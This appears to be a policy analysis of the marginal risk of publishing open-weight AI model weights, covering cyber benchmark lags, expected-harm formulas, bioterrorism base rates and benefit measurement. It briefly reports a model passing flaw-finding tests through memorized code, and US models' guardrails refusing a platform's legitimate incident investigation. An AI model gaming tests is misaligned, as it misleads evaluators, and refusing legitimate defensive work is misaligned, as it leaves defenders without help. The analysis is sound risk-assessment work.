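Some of the disagreement may come from the dates used to measure the gap. AISI counts from one model's release to the other's. In late October, Mantell and Stewart (2026) described Epoch AI's result differently in *The Epoch Brief*, writing that the best open model scores about the same as the top closed models "from 6-7 months ago". Read literally, that means March or April, when Mythos Preview appeared. Epoch AI and Anthropic may therefore have found nearly the same match but counted from different dates.

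The choice of tasks matters more, because open models tend to do better on short tasks than on long ones, where a single failure can end the attempt. *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, by Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, reports that GLM-5.2 performed in the same range overall as GPT-5.2 and Opus 4.6, but less reliably. GLM-5.2 often completed the early stages of a long attack but never finished one.

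An average score can also hide a model's failure to achieve the most serious outcomes. AISI and CAISI tested Moonshot's earlier model Kimi K3 on ExploitBench, which has 41 tasks based on known flaws in the software behind the Chrome browser (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026). Kimi K3 scored 32%, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2, but it did not achieve the test's most serious outcome, full control over what the target runs, in any of the tasks. The strongest closed models achieved it in 20 tasks on average, so an attacker who needed full control did not yet have a substitute.

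Public benchmarks can make open models look closer to closed models than they are, because developers may have trained on the answers. CAISI measured 75% for GLM-5.2 and 90% for Mythos Preview on SWE-Bench Verified, a public programming test, but 42% and 80% on a programming test that it keeps private. When Irregular tested whether GLM-5.3 could find flaws planted in open-source code, code that the model had memorized contributed to about 80% of the successful runs examined (Pogorelec, 2026, *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*). Irregular has seen closed models rely on memorized code too, so this inflates scores for both kinds of model, but nobody knows whether it does so equally.

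Other errors have the opposite effect. AISI thinks it slightly underestimated the open models because it made no special effort to get their best performance.

Testers also disagree on whether open models are further behind in cybersecurity than in general capability. CAISI found a shorter lag for GLM-5.2 in cybersecurity than overall, while Epoch AI's cybersecurity figure is longer than the average lag of four months it has measured in general capability since January 2026. Because each estimate uses different models and tests, a range of four to seven months for cybersecurity is about as precise as the evidence supports. Such comparisons are much rarer in biology, but a test by the nonprofit SaferAI put GLM-5.2 a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

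### What a five-month lag does to the sum

Suppose a developer is deciding whether to publish a model's weights, and a comparable open model will come out in five months regardless. The release then adds only about five months of harm and benefit.

With invented figures, say misuse costs $20 million a month and legitimate use is worth $50 million a month. Over two years:

| Attackers' substitute arrives | Legitimate users' substitute arrives | Added harm | Added benefit | Net benefit |
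|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not within two years | Not within two years | $480m | $1,200m | +$720m |
| After 5 months | After 5 months | $100m | $250m | +$150m |
| After 5 months | After 1 month | $100m | $50m | −$50m |
| After 1 month | After 5 months | $20m | $250m | +$230m |

If everyone will get a substitute at the same time, a release does less good and less harm, but its net benefit keeps the same sign. "Someone else will release this soon" is therefore not a reason to publish, because the substitute removes most of the release's benefit as well as the harm. The sign changes in the third row, where legitimate users will soon get an equivalent closed model whose account checks keep attackers out.

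The substitute's arrival date is a forecast, and using only the most likely date can mislead. If there is an 80% chance that the substitute arrives after five months and a 20% chance that it doesn't arrive within the two years, the expected wait is 8.8 months, and the expected harm is $176 million instead of $100 million. The expected benefit grows in the same proportion.

The calculation also assumes that harm arrives at a steady rate. A new attack capability may instead cause a burst of damage when it first becomes available, while existing flaws are still unpatched. Early release then moves the burst forward by five months and adds only the damage that defenders would have prevented by preparing during that time. If the burst would cost $300 million now and $200 million after five months of preparation, the release adds $100 million in harm. It adds almost none if defenders would not have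 used the time to prepare.

In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (2026), Nathan Lambert, who writes about open models, applies similar reasoning to Mythos Preview. He quotes his earlier argument that publishing the model's weights in April would have accelerated the risk but not caused a step change in it, since GLM-5.3 had reached that level and little seemed to have happened. By the end of October, after a wave of critical flaw disclosures, he still largely held this view but was "nervous about it". The harm from such an acceleration depends on what defenders would have done with the extra months.

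Uren (2026) declared the question settled too early in a June newsletter headlined "Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot". The best open model then was GLM-5.2, which scored 21% on ExploitBench in CAISI's tests, against 57% for Mythos Preview. The headline would have been much more accurate two months later.

### Whose substitute

What a particular person could get without the release depends on their access to other models, as well as on the lag between open and closed models. When AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3, they switched off the closed models' safeguards to measure those models' full ability, and CAISI did the same in its capability tests of GLM-5.2. Most attackers cannot switch off those safeguards, and the public never had access to Mythos Preview. For someone without special access, the leading open model may be the most capable attack tool available, even if it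 is months behind the frontier.

How much the release of GLM-5.3 adds depends on which models analysts compare it with. It appears to add little compared with Mythos Preview, which was already at about the same level, but it adds a good deal compared with the open models that attackers already had. GLM-5.2 completed none of Irregular's long attack scenarios, while GLM-5.3 completed three of 13. Japan's AI Safety Institute rated GLM-5.3's ability to develop attack code at more than twice its predecessor's, according to a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超* (2026).

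A rival closed model can also be a substitute, but only for some purposes. *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (Ho, 2026) considers the case made by skeptics of the alarm about Mythos Preview, who note that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched it on several cyber benchmarks. In CAISI's tests, GPT-5.5 did slightly better than Mythos Preview on a set of security puzzles (71% against 66%) but much worse at building attacks (41% against 57%). A criminal who uses GPT-5.5 through OpenAI's service also has to get past its safeguards and risks losing the account.

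An open release might save a state agency a few weeks, or nothing, because the agency has other ways to get the capability. A lone offender may have to wait for an open model that runs on ordinary hardware. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes an August 2025 finding that models small enough for a home computer match frontier models within a year. For someone who wants to work entirely in private, that may be a better estimate of the wait than four to seven months, although renting computing power would shorten the wait. Privacy may matter a lot to criminals. Saxe argues in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency* that no single task holds most of them back, and that a privately run agent could help them with many tasks at once.

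Defenders can lack substitutes too. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that when Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, investigated a break-in, the guardrails on leading US models blocked its requests for help, so it used GLM-5.2 instead. The US models would have ranked above GLM-5.2 on a benchmark, but Hugging Face could not substitute them for GLM-5.2 in that investigation.

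Models that score the same can also differ in price. On tasks that both models always solved, AISI paid $12.50 per task for Opus 4.5 and estimated 28 cents for DeepSeek V4-Pro. Someone with a fixed budget could make more than forty times as many attempts with the cheaper model, an advantage that is not captured by measuring the lag between models in months.

### When a release speeds up its own substitutes

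The effect of a release depends on when a substitute would have arrived without it. The release can itself make a substitute arrive sooner, for instance through distillation, in which a developer trains its model on another model's outputs. Suppose a rival would have needed five months alone but catches up in three by distilling the new model. The release gave attackers the capability five months early, and for the last two of those months they could get it from both developers. An observer who sees the three-month lag may conclude that the release made a difference for only three months.

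The published lags were all measured while companies sold access to most of their leading models, so withholding a model completely might delay others for longer than those lags suggest. How much longer depends on how well developers can transfer dangerous skills through distillation, which trains one model on another's answers. Anthropic's filters block advanced requests about attacks, which would leave few such answers to copy. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* gives this as a possible reason why Kimi K3 could match Western models on standard benchmarks and still be weak at building attacks.

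GLM-5.3 casts doubt on that reassurance. Z.ai announced it about a month after Kimi K3, and it came close to Mythos Preview at this skill, although few people had had access to Mythos Preview. Earlier in the year, a White House memorandum had said that distilled models only appear comparable "on select benchmarks". In April, *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled* (Lebovic, 2026) replied that this was no longer consistently true, and gave GLM-5.1's cybersecurity skills as a counterexample.

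### The shifting baseline

If each developer measures its model against what is already available, every release raises the baseline for the next. Suppose ten releases in a row each raise the yearly chance of a serious attack by a tenth. Every developer can truthfully report a small marginal risk, but after the tenth release the chance is 2.6 times what it was at the start.

Open models have followed this pattern in capability, though the same has not been shown for harm. By December 2026, AISI judged that open models' lag behind the frontier had broadly held since July, while their cyber capability had risen. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that the two OpenAI models broke into a simulated network with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in, succeeding in every completed run. OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol had failed every time. If the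 lag holds, an open-weight model will be able to do the same in 2027, and its developer will be able to say that it adds little to what already exists.

When releases come one after another, the marginal estimates add up to the whole increase in risk. The mistake is to approve each release because its own step is small, and the remedy is to keep a running total and set a limit on it. The problem is harder when two developers plan to publish equivalent models in the same week. Each can correctly say that its own decision changes almost nothing, because the other will publish anyway. The two marginal risks then add up to roughly zero, although the two releases together cause all of the added harm. That harm is counted only if both decisions are assessed together.

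One reply is to use a fixed historical baseline, comparing every model with the tools people had on a chosen date, such as the day before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Later releases then can't make the next one look safer. But the harm attributed to a developer's model would include harm that others have already made possible. A company offering a closed model with strong safeguards could fail the test even though attackers already have an equally capable open model, and blocking the closed model would protect nobody. Defenses also change after the chosen date, so a model that would have been dangerous then may be less dangerous now.

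A single developer choosing among release options needs the current baseline, because it controls only its own model. A government that can set rules for every developer also needs the fixed baseline, because it can affect the total across developers.

A stricter version of the current baseline counts only substitutes that already exist and that the attackers in question can use. Under this version, both developers in the same-week example would be responsible for the added harm. However, it overstates harm whenever a substitute is on the way. In April 2026 it would have attributed years of misuse to a release of Mythos Preview's weights, although an open model nearly matched Mythos Preview within five months.

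## From uplift to expected harm: attack base rates and risk models

A trial may show that a model makes people five times as likely to succeed at some task, but if their success rate was one in a million, it is still only five in a million. To estimate expected harm, analysts also need to know how many people will try and how much damage a successful attack would do.

### The formula

For one kind of attack over one year:

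Added harm = N × (p₁ − p₀) × H + E × p₁ × H

N is the number of attempts that would happen anyway. Each has a chance p₀ of succeeding without the release and p₁ with it, and H is the average harm per success. E is the number of extra attempts by people who would not have tried without the release, so all of p₁ counts for them, not just the increase from p₀. Adding up the results for every kind of attack gives M, the harm that attackers add.

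Suppose ten people a year each attempt an attack that would kill a million people, and a model raises their chance of success from 0.1% to 0.5%. If the number of attempts stays the same, releasing the model adds 10 × 0.004 × 1,000,000 = 40,000 expected deaths a year. This is an average of one more successful attack every 25 years, so most years would have no successful attacks, and a given decade would probably have none either.

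With only one attempt a year, the estimate falls to 4,000 deaths, and with a hundred it rises to 400,000. Trials can measure uplift but not the number of would-be attackers, so the best-measured input may matter less than one that nobody has measured. Ten new attackers using the model would add 50,000 expected deaths a year, more than the model adds by helping the original ten.

The change in success probability is also hard to estimate, because an attack usually has several steps and a trial may cover only one. Modest help with every step can increase the chance of success more than perfect help with a single step. If an attack has five steps and the attacker has an even chance at each, 3% of attempts succeed. A model that makes one step certain doubles this to 6%, while a model that raises the chance at every step from 50% to 75% increases it to 24%.

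### Base rates for common attacks

A base rate of attack is how often people attempt a kind of attack, or succeed at it, without the new model. For common crimes, analysts can estimate it from police reports, company surveys and incident databases. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) did this for nine kinds of cyberattack in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*. One of their scenarios involves groups of about ten criminals who extort companies with 75 to 250 employees by stealing and locking their data.

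No register of such groups exists, so the researchers started from an estimated 700 crews that carry out attacks with software supplied by larger gangs. They narrowed these by size, target and method to about ten groups, though they thought anything from one to 40 was plausible. They settled on 200 attempts per group a year, because the working time of ten people suggested a ceiling of about 150 and past victim counts suggested 350. They put the chance of success at 6.4% and the average cost to the victim at about $0.8 million, most of it for recovery rather than the ransom. Multiplying the four figures gives about $102 million a year.

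As a check, the researchers scaled the implied ransom income up to all crews and got about $600 million. A company that tracks cryptocurrency payments put the worldwide total for 2024 at $813 million. The agreement supports the product of the factors but not each individual factor, since twice as many attempts at half the success rate would give the same total.

Even for a crime this common, estimates of the share of victims who pay differ. Some sources put it at about 30%, while a large survey found 56%, perhaps because companies answered about their worst incident. The average payment in the same survey series rose 2.6-fold in one year and fell by half in a later one, so a figure from two years ago may be badly out of date.

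Undetected attempts can also distort estimates. As Murray and colleagues note, attackers mostly publicize their successes, and victims often keep quiet to protect their reputations. The effect of missing attempts depends on how the analyst expresses uplift. Suppose a database records ten attempts and one success in a year, but another ninety attempts failed unnoticed. The true success rate was 1%, not 10%. If the analyst expects a model to double the success rate, the estimate is one extra success either way. If the analyst expects it to add five percentage points, the estimate is half an extra success with ten attempts, but five with a hundred. Undetected successes cause a different error, because they make the existing harm look too small. Espionage is an obvious example, since a good spy leaves no sign of a break-in.

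### When there are almost no cases

Biological terrorism has far fewer recorded cases. Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, draws on a database of 581 attempts by terrorists to obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, of which 263 succeeded. Of the 48 individuals who sought biological agents, 10 obtained them. An older survey of the twentieth century found 14 cases of terrorists interested in biological weapons, eight of whom acquired some. Righetti warns that such lists probably overrepresent successes, because they are easier to observe than failures. Most of these people also sought something much simpler than a virus that spreads between humans, and no terrorist has yet caused an epidemic.

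A record with no events can still set an upper limit on the risk. If an event has probability p each year, independently of other years, the chance of n years without an event is (1 − p)ⁿ. This falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, a shortcut known as the rule of three. Fifty years without an event therefore rule out, at 95% confidence, only yearly probabilities above about 6%. If each event would kill a million people, the record is consistent with anything from zero to 60,000 expected deaths a year.

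Because the record leaves so much uncertain, Righetti builds an estimate from separate components. He considers individuals, or groups of up to five, who deliberately cause an epidemic that kills more than 10,000 people. He estimates how many people have relevant training, what share of them could do the laboratory work and overcome the practical obstacles, and how many of those would try in a given year. He then assumes that about 20% of releases would grow into an epidemic and that an epidemic would kill 2.5 million people.

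| | Without advanced AI help | With AI help in the laboratory and in planning |
|---|---|---|
| People able to do it | 89,000 | 981,000 |
| Chance of such an epidemic per year | 0.15% | 1% |
| Expected deaths per year | 2,000 | 14,000 |
| 90% range for expected deaths | 146–35,000 | 1,200–305,000 |

The right-hand column shows a hypothetical case in which AI enables another 10% of science and engineering graduates to make a virus as complex as influenza, and nobody takes new precautions. The number of capable people grows elevenfold, but the chance of an epidemic grows only about sevenfold, because Righetti expects the newcomers to be less inclined to try than specialist biologists. He also assumes that non-specialists would try about twice as often as they do now, which corresponds to the E term in the formula.

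Six experts and five superforecasters reviewed the work, and their median estimate of the yearly chance of an epidemic rose from 0.1% to 0.6%, somewhat less than Righetti's. We can't tell from history which estimate is closer. Fifty years without an epidemic would have a probability of 93% if the true yearly risk were 0.15%, and 61% if it were 1%, so such a record would be only weak evidence for the lower figure.

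### A six-step method

The ransomware estimate was the starting point for a larger calculation that also covers what AI adds. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes the general method. The nonprofit SaferAI developed it for several kinds of AI risk but has so far tested it in depth only on cyberattacks.

The first step is to choose scenarios. Combining types of attacker, target and attack gives about 560 possibilities in cybersecurity, too many to model, so the researchers kept mainly those that are common in practice or where AI seems likely to help. The second step is to break each scenario into the number of attackers, the attempts each one makes, the chance of success and the damage per success. The researchers also divided the chance of success into the stages of an attack. Smaller stages are easier to match with a test of AI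 ability, but if experts picture different attacks while judging different stages, their combined estimate may not match any real attack.

In the third step they estimate the risk without AI, such as the $102 million above, and have a specialist review the estimate. To test whether a specialist would notice mistakes, they secretly falsified three of the twelve probabilities they sent to one reviewer, who objected to all three. This is encouraging, but the test covered only one reviewer and one scenario.

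The fourth step is to choose indicators of what an AI model can do. The researchers use benchmarks because uplift trials are expensive and soon go out of date. Their cyber scenarios use Cybench, a set of 40 security puzzles, and BountyBench, which has 40 tasks based on real software flaws.

The fifth step turns benchmark results into estimates of uplift. Experts consider a task and estimate, for example, how many groups would attack and how often they would succeed if it were the hardest task a model could solve. Each expert answers alone, discusses the answers with the others, then answers again. For every question, they give a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the truth lies in that range. This is a form of expert elicitation, a structured way of collecting judgments so that other people can combine and examine them.

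Estimating these risks takes a lot of work. Murray and colleagues invited 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. Each had to make about fifty estimates for the ransomware scenario alone. For the other eight scenarios, the researchers used a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, which answered in the roles of five different security specialists.

In the sixth step, a computer draws a value for each factor from one expert's range, multiplies the values and repeats the process thousands of times. The output is a range of possible losses with a probability for each, so an analyst can report, for example, the chance that yearly damage exceeds $1 billion.

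### What the cyber model found

For the ransomware scenario, the simulated experts gave these most likely values:

| | Without AI | With the best AI of late 2025 | With AI that solves every benchmark task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups attacking | 10 | 12 | 18 |
| Attempts per group per year | 200 | 215 | 250 |
| Recovery cost per success | $0.65m | $0.70m | $0.76m |
| Total harm per year | $102m | $103m | $196m |
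| 90% range for total harm | – | $9m–$1.7bn | $30m–$2.9bn |

The first total comes from simple multiplication and the other two are the most common results of a simulation, so the near match between $102 million and $103 million does not show that AI made no difference. The last two totals can be compared with each other, and the most likely loss roughly doubles from the second to the third. But their 90% ranges overlap almost completely, and the top of the 2025 range is about 200 times the bottom.

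The choice of experts also matters more than the choice of AI model. The nine human experts predicted much larger increases for the same scenario than the language model did, in places more than ten times as large. The language model's estimates may be too low, or the humans' too high, and there is no record of outcomes to check either against.

The 2025 models increased the estimated risk in seven of the nine scenarios and reduced it in two. Both exceptions involved relatively capable attackers, whom the simulated experts thought AI tools would slow down or mislead. In at least one other scenario, the simulated experts did not expect AI to help much with sophisticated attacks. Mythos Preview and GLM-5.3 have since built such attacks by themselves, so the right-hand column of the table is probably a better guide to late 2026 than the middle one.

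These totals compare a world with AI to a world without it, so they do not measure the marginal risk of one release. If one release accounted for the whole difference between the last two columns, the most likely added harm would be about $93 million a year. The calculation also assumes that attackers can use the model without restriction and ignores any improvement in defense. Murray and colleagues call the results illustrative and advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers.

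### Forecasts of a human-caused epidemic

It is also possible to skip the separate factors and ask people for the final probability. Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, did this with 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 leading generalist forecasters. The participants estimated the chance that humans would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028, first unconditionally and then on various assumptions about AI. Most of the experts had doctorates, and 59% had experience of both biosecurity and laboratory research, according to Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*. Their median answers were:

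| Assumption | Chance in 2028 |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on a written troubleshooting test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with strong safeguards and compulsory screening of DNA orders | 0.4% |

The last row assumes both that AI companies protect their models against attempts to get around safeguards and that the law requires companies selling synthetic DNA to check their customers and orders. The experts thought these measures together would remove almost all of the added risk. In a related question, the AI measures included keeping the weights of leading models private, so the result gives little reason to expect the same reduction with open-weight models.

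Most participants did not expect AI to match the virologists until after 2030. The researchers ran the test and found that OpenAI's o3 model had done so by April 2025. Taken literally, the forecasts implied that the risk was by then 1.5% rather than 0.3%.

Later forecasts suggest that people did not draw that conclusion. Parry and colleagues surveyed their 77 forecasters before the results of the Boston laboratory trial came out, and the median chance of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028 was again 0.3%. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because this was a different panel and the question also covered outbreaks that cause $1 trillion in damage. Still, the later figure would probably have been higher if forecasters had believed that the virology test marked a fivefold rise in danger. Perhaps they had not heard of the test result, or perhaps success on a written test seemed less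 alarming once it had happened.

The trial's results changed the forecasts slightly. Of the 65 forecasters who answered again after learning that models had not clearly helped novices, 26 lowered their forecast, 30 kept it the same and nine raised it, and the median fell to 0.2%. The forecasters also considered a future trial in which 25% of people with models succeed and only 5% of people without them. This fivefold uplift only about doubled their median forecast of the risk, to 0.7%. This may be partly because the question included accidents, such as leaks from professional laboratories, which would hardly be affected by giving novices more help.

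Expected harm depends on the number of deaths as well as the probability. The rise from 0.3% to 1.5% means at least 1,200 more expected deaths a year, since this kind of epidemic kills at least 100,000 people. If such epidemics killed 2.5 million people on average, the same rise would mean 30,000 more.

### Sorting the evidence: plausibility, performance and observed use

A single figure can hide which inputs were measured and which were guessed. To keep track of this, *The PPOu Framework* (Goldstein and Sastry, 2024) sorts evidence about whether people will misuse an AI system into three stages.

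Misuse is plausible if the system can do the harmful task at all, even once. Developers usually test this through red-teaming, in which testers behave like malicious users. A failed attempt doesn't rule misuse out, because a better prompt or an extra tool might have succeeded. Goldstein and Sastry therefore suggest a safety margin, under which testers treat misuse as plausible if a model comes close to doing the task and further training or better tools could close the gap.

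Performance is how well the system does the task, how reliably and at what cost, compared with the other methods an attacker could use. Uplift trials, benchmarks and the marginal-risk comparisons with existing tools all provide evidence of it. Observed use concerns whether people actually misuse the system in this way. The evidence comes from companies that monitor their users, from journalists and other investigators, and from incident databases. Because attackers try to hide, the known cases may not be typical.

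The first two stages concern the formula's change in success probability, while observed use is the most direct evidence about the number of attempts. The framework doesn't estimate harm and has no rule for combining the stages, but it does show where evidence is missing. In cybersecurity there is evidence at all three stages, including reports from 2025 of criminals who got real help from AI. For biological attacks there is a good deal of evidence on plausibility, some on performance, and almost none on observed use. In October 2026 the Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* still treated the first major terrorist attack with AI help as a future event.

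That absence offers limited reassurance because capable models have existed for only a short time. Even three years without such an event are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a yearly chance as high as 63%. Actual use can also be observed only after release, which is too late to change a decision to publish weights.

### How much the guesses matter

Critics most often complain that these models present guesses as calculations. Estimates of Righetti's inputs do vary widely. The share of laboratory biologists with doctorates who could make a known virus was 55% to 75% based on an earlier expert panel, about 11% based on a forecasting survey, and about 13% based on error rates from other technical work. Righetti chose 20%. For graduates in other sciences, two of the methods gave 1% and 0.02%, a fiftyfold difference. Judgments about the final risk vary even more. In the first survey by Parry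 and colleagues, the middle half of the forecasts ran from 0.005% to 1%.

Defenders of the method accept this but reply that anyone deciding on a release is guessing anyway. A written estimate at least lets others see which guess they disagree with, and evidence can later replace that guess. The Boston trial, for example, replaced a guess about how often novices succeed without AI with a measured rate. Murray and colleagues add that a numerical model can be shown to be wrong. If it predicts a tenfold rise in damage and no rise appears, something in the model is wrong, whereas nobody can refute a prediction of "significant" risk.

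A decision may also need less precision than a forecast. In the invented example, each attempt adds 4,000 expected deaths, so a government that would tolerate at most 1,000 a year only has to judge whether there will be more than one attempt every four years. That is still hard to judge, but it is a much narrower question than exactly how many attempts there will be.

### Rare disasters and the average

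Expected harm is an average, and a few extreme outcomes can make up nearly all of it. Suppose that 99% of successful attacks in the invented example would kill 1,000 people and 1% would kill 100 million. The average is still about a million deaths per successful attack, so the added harm is about 40,000 deaths a year. An analyst who used the typical outcome of 1,000 deaths instead of the average would estimate the added harm at 40 deaths a year.

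Expert elicitation handles such cases badly because people struggle to judge the likelihood and size of extreme outcomes. Murray and colleagues say their method probably underestimates risk where rare, very large losses are possible, and recommend modeling these separately. Their results show the problem on a small scale in the two scenarios where AI appeared to lower the risk. The simulated experts gave narrower ranges than the estimates without AI, which cut off the highest losses and lowered the average, even where the experts expected little change.

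Reporting the median has a similar effect. Righetti's 14,000 expected deaths is the median of his simulation, while multiplying his 1% chance by his 2.5 million deaths gives 25,000. Adding up benefits and harms requires the average. An analyst can reduce some of this problem by also stating the chance that losses exceed a given size, which matters to a government that cares more about avoiding a catastrophe than about the average.

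### When skill stops being the bottleneck

Past attack rates reflect a time when certain attacks were very difficult. According to Righetti, the most common explanation for the absence of epidemic terrorism is that the work is technically hard, which is partly why so few people attempt it. If AI makes the work easier, attempts may rise along with the success rate. In the invented example, a rise from ten attempts to fifty would bring the added harm to 240,000 deaths a year instead of 40,000. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that their calculations do not link attempts and success rates, although a better chance of success would probably attract more attackers. The usual approach of multiplying a base rate fails for an attack that nobody attempts today, since any multiple of zero is zero.

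The best counterargument is that many people already have the skills and do not misuse them. Righetti estimates that about 33,000 biologists with doctorates could make a dangerous virus in a laboratory. If none of them had released one in 20 years, the rule of three would put the yearly rate below about 4.5 per million such people. This suggests that very few people want to cause an epidemic, and that this lack of intent would still limit attacks even if lack of skill no longer did.

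But the same rate among the roughly 900,000 people whom AI would newly enable in Righetti's scenario would still allow about four releases a year. Righetti himself assumes a far lower rate, a small fraction of one attempt per million capable people. People who complete a doctorate may differ from those who would learn from a chatbot, since long training gives them a career to lose and colleagues who might notice something wrong. These restraints may not deter everyone, since investigators suspected Bruce Ivins, a scientist at a US Army laboratory, of sending the 2001 anthrax letters.

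## Measuring the benefits

Analysts use productivity experiments, surveys of what a tool is worth to people, categorized usage logs and counts of defensive work to estimate what legitimate users gain (B) and the harm that defenders prevent (D). The results come as percentages, dollars, shares of messages and numbers of flaws, so analysts cannot simply add them up.

### From code written to software used

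A productivity experiment is like an uplift trial with legitimate users, and it measures the percentage change in their output. Most studies of generative AI find gains of 15% to 50% on single tasks, according to *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026). Results for programming agents vary more. Some studies found gains of 35% to 40%, but in a randomized trial by Becker and colleagues (2025), agents made experienced developers 19% less productive.

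The size of the gain also depends on which output researchers count. Demirer and colleagues followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, as they adopted three generations of AI tools. The first completes lines of code, the second works alongside the programmer and the third carries out whole tasks alone. This was not a randomized experiment. The researchers compared each adopter with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier, because many apparent non-users in the same year were probably using AI privately. They estimated these effects for developers who adopted all three kinds of tool:

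| Output | Compared with no AI tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases (versions packaged for use) | 1.3 times |

Coding activity, measured in commits, therefore rose by 180% and releases by only 30%. Demirer and colleagues explain the difference by the human work that remains, such as reviewing code and managing releases. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between what AI produces and the human effort that follows. An elasticity of zero would mean that neither could replace the other at all. A standard production function with an elasticity of 0.25 is

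Y = (½A⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3)

where Y is finished software, A is the code that AI writes and H is human review. For illustration, the two count equally here and both start at 1. Doubling A then raises Y by 21%, and even an unlimited supply of code would raise it by only 26% unless people also did more reviewing.

Software benefits people only if someone uses it. Demirer and colleagues also examined four marketplaces, including Apple's and Google's app stores. The number of new apps grew in most of them, but total use of new apps in their first three months, measured by ratings or downloads, rose in none. A growing share of new apps failed to reach a modest audience. The extra apps may be poor, or people may need more time to find the good ones. The data also leave out software that companies build for themselves, so the lack of growth in use does not prove that the benefit is zero.

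Reimers and Waldfogel, cited by Demirer and colleagues, found a similar pattern on Amazon, where language models tripled the number of new books between 2022 and 2025 while average quality fell. *So where are all the AI apps?* (2026) tries to exclude worthless output, such as empty demonstrations, by tracking only the 15,000 Python packages downloaded most in December 2025. It counts how often developers update each package, but this still measures activity rather than benefit, since some updates may repair mistakes that AI introduced.

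Heavy use of AI can also bring little gain. Utrecht University's *Productivity of AI use in software coding not equal among users* reports that AI had raised programmers' productivity by an estimated 3.6% by the end of 2024. Less experienced programmers used AI for 37% of their code and experienced ones for 27%, but only the experienced programmers became more productive.

### What people would accept to give a tool up

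Consumer surplus is the value people get from a product beyond what they pay for it. Economists can estimate it by offering people various sums to go without the product for a month and recording which offers they accept. In a 2025 article in The Wall Street Journal, Collis and Brynjolfsson reported that US users of generative AI wanted an average of $98 to give it up for a month. Across about 82 million users, that comes to nearly $100 billion a year.

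This method comes closest to expressing B in money, but $98 is the value of all generative AI, not of a single new model. Suppose someone would want $98 a month to give up generative AI altogether but only $5 a month to go back to last year's model. The new model is then worth $5 a month to that person. Researchers could estimate this figure by paying people to use an older model for a month.

A tool's value to its user can also differ from its value to society. A freelancer may pay for a model only to keep up with rivals who have one, and a scammer may value it highly. But a survey of users misses people who benefit without using the model, such as the customers of a bank whose programmers used it to fix a flaw.

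### What usage logs can add

Developers can also have a model sort users' conversations by topic, which gives the share of use in each category. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) applied this method to OpenAI's chatbot and found that nearly 80% of conversations involved practical guidance, looking for information or writing, while 4.2% of messages involved programming. Productivity studies of programmers therefore provide little evidence about most uses of a general chatbot.

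Usage logs show what people asked for, but usually not whether the answer was right or whether they could have found it elsewhere. The logs also don't cover open-weight models that people run on their own machines. In a release decision, logs may be most useful for counting how many legitimate requests resemble dangerous ones, because safeguards are most likely to block those.

### From a flaw found to an attack prevented

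OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* (2026) says of software flaws that "discovery alone does not protect users". After a flaw is found, someone has to confirm that it is real, the software's maintainers have to fix it, and users have to install the fix. The discovery prevents harm only if an attacker who would have exploited the flaw then fails, and D consists only of that prevented harm.

The most detailed counts come from the open-source scanning that Anthropic does alongside the work of its partners in Project Glasswing. On November 2, 2026, Anthropic (2026) gave these totals:

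| Stage | Flaws |
|---|---|
| Candidates that models found | 37,966 |
| Candidates that outside security firms reviewed | 6,376 |
| Candidates that the firms confirmed | 6,009 |
| Reports sent to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Reports that maintainers acknowledged | 3,635 |
| Flaws that maintainers fixed | 629 |
| Fixes that users installed | No count |
| Attacks prevented | No count |

Maintainers had fixed 629, or about 12%, of the flaws reported to them. The percentage is low partly because many of the reports were recent. By May 22, there had been 1,596 reports and 97 fixes, according to Openwall (2026), which hosts a security mailing list. Even if all 629 fixes were for flaws reported by that date, about 60% of those flaws would still have had no known fix more than five months later. Anthropic may be missing some fixes that maintainers did not announce, but it also acknowledges a shortage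 of people to check and repair flaws. Some maintainers asked it to send reports more slowly.

Companies can fix their own code faster. Anthropic counted more than 2,100 flaws that users had repaired with Claude Opus 4.7 in the first three weeks of a scanning product for businesses. Opus 4.7 was already on general sale, so defenders could have had that benefit without Mythos Preview, which matters for the counterfactual.

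Not every confirmed flaw is worth fixing. The security firms confirmed 94.2% of the candidates they reviewed, but Anthropic's figure includes flaws that others had already reported and flaws that maintainers do not intend to fix. Maintainers also rate the flaws as less serious than Claude does. Among findings that both had rated, Claude rated 91.5% as high or critical, while maintainers rated 51.3% that way (Garrity, *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, 2026).

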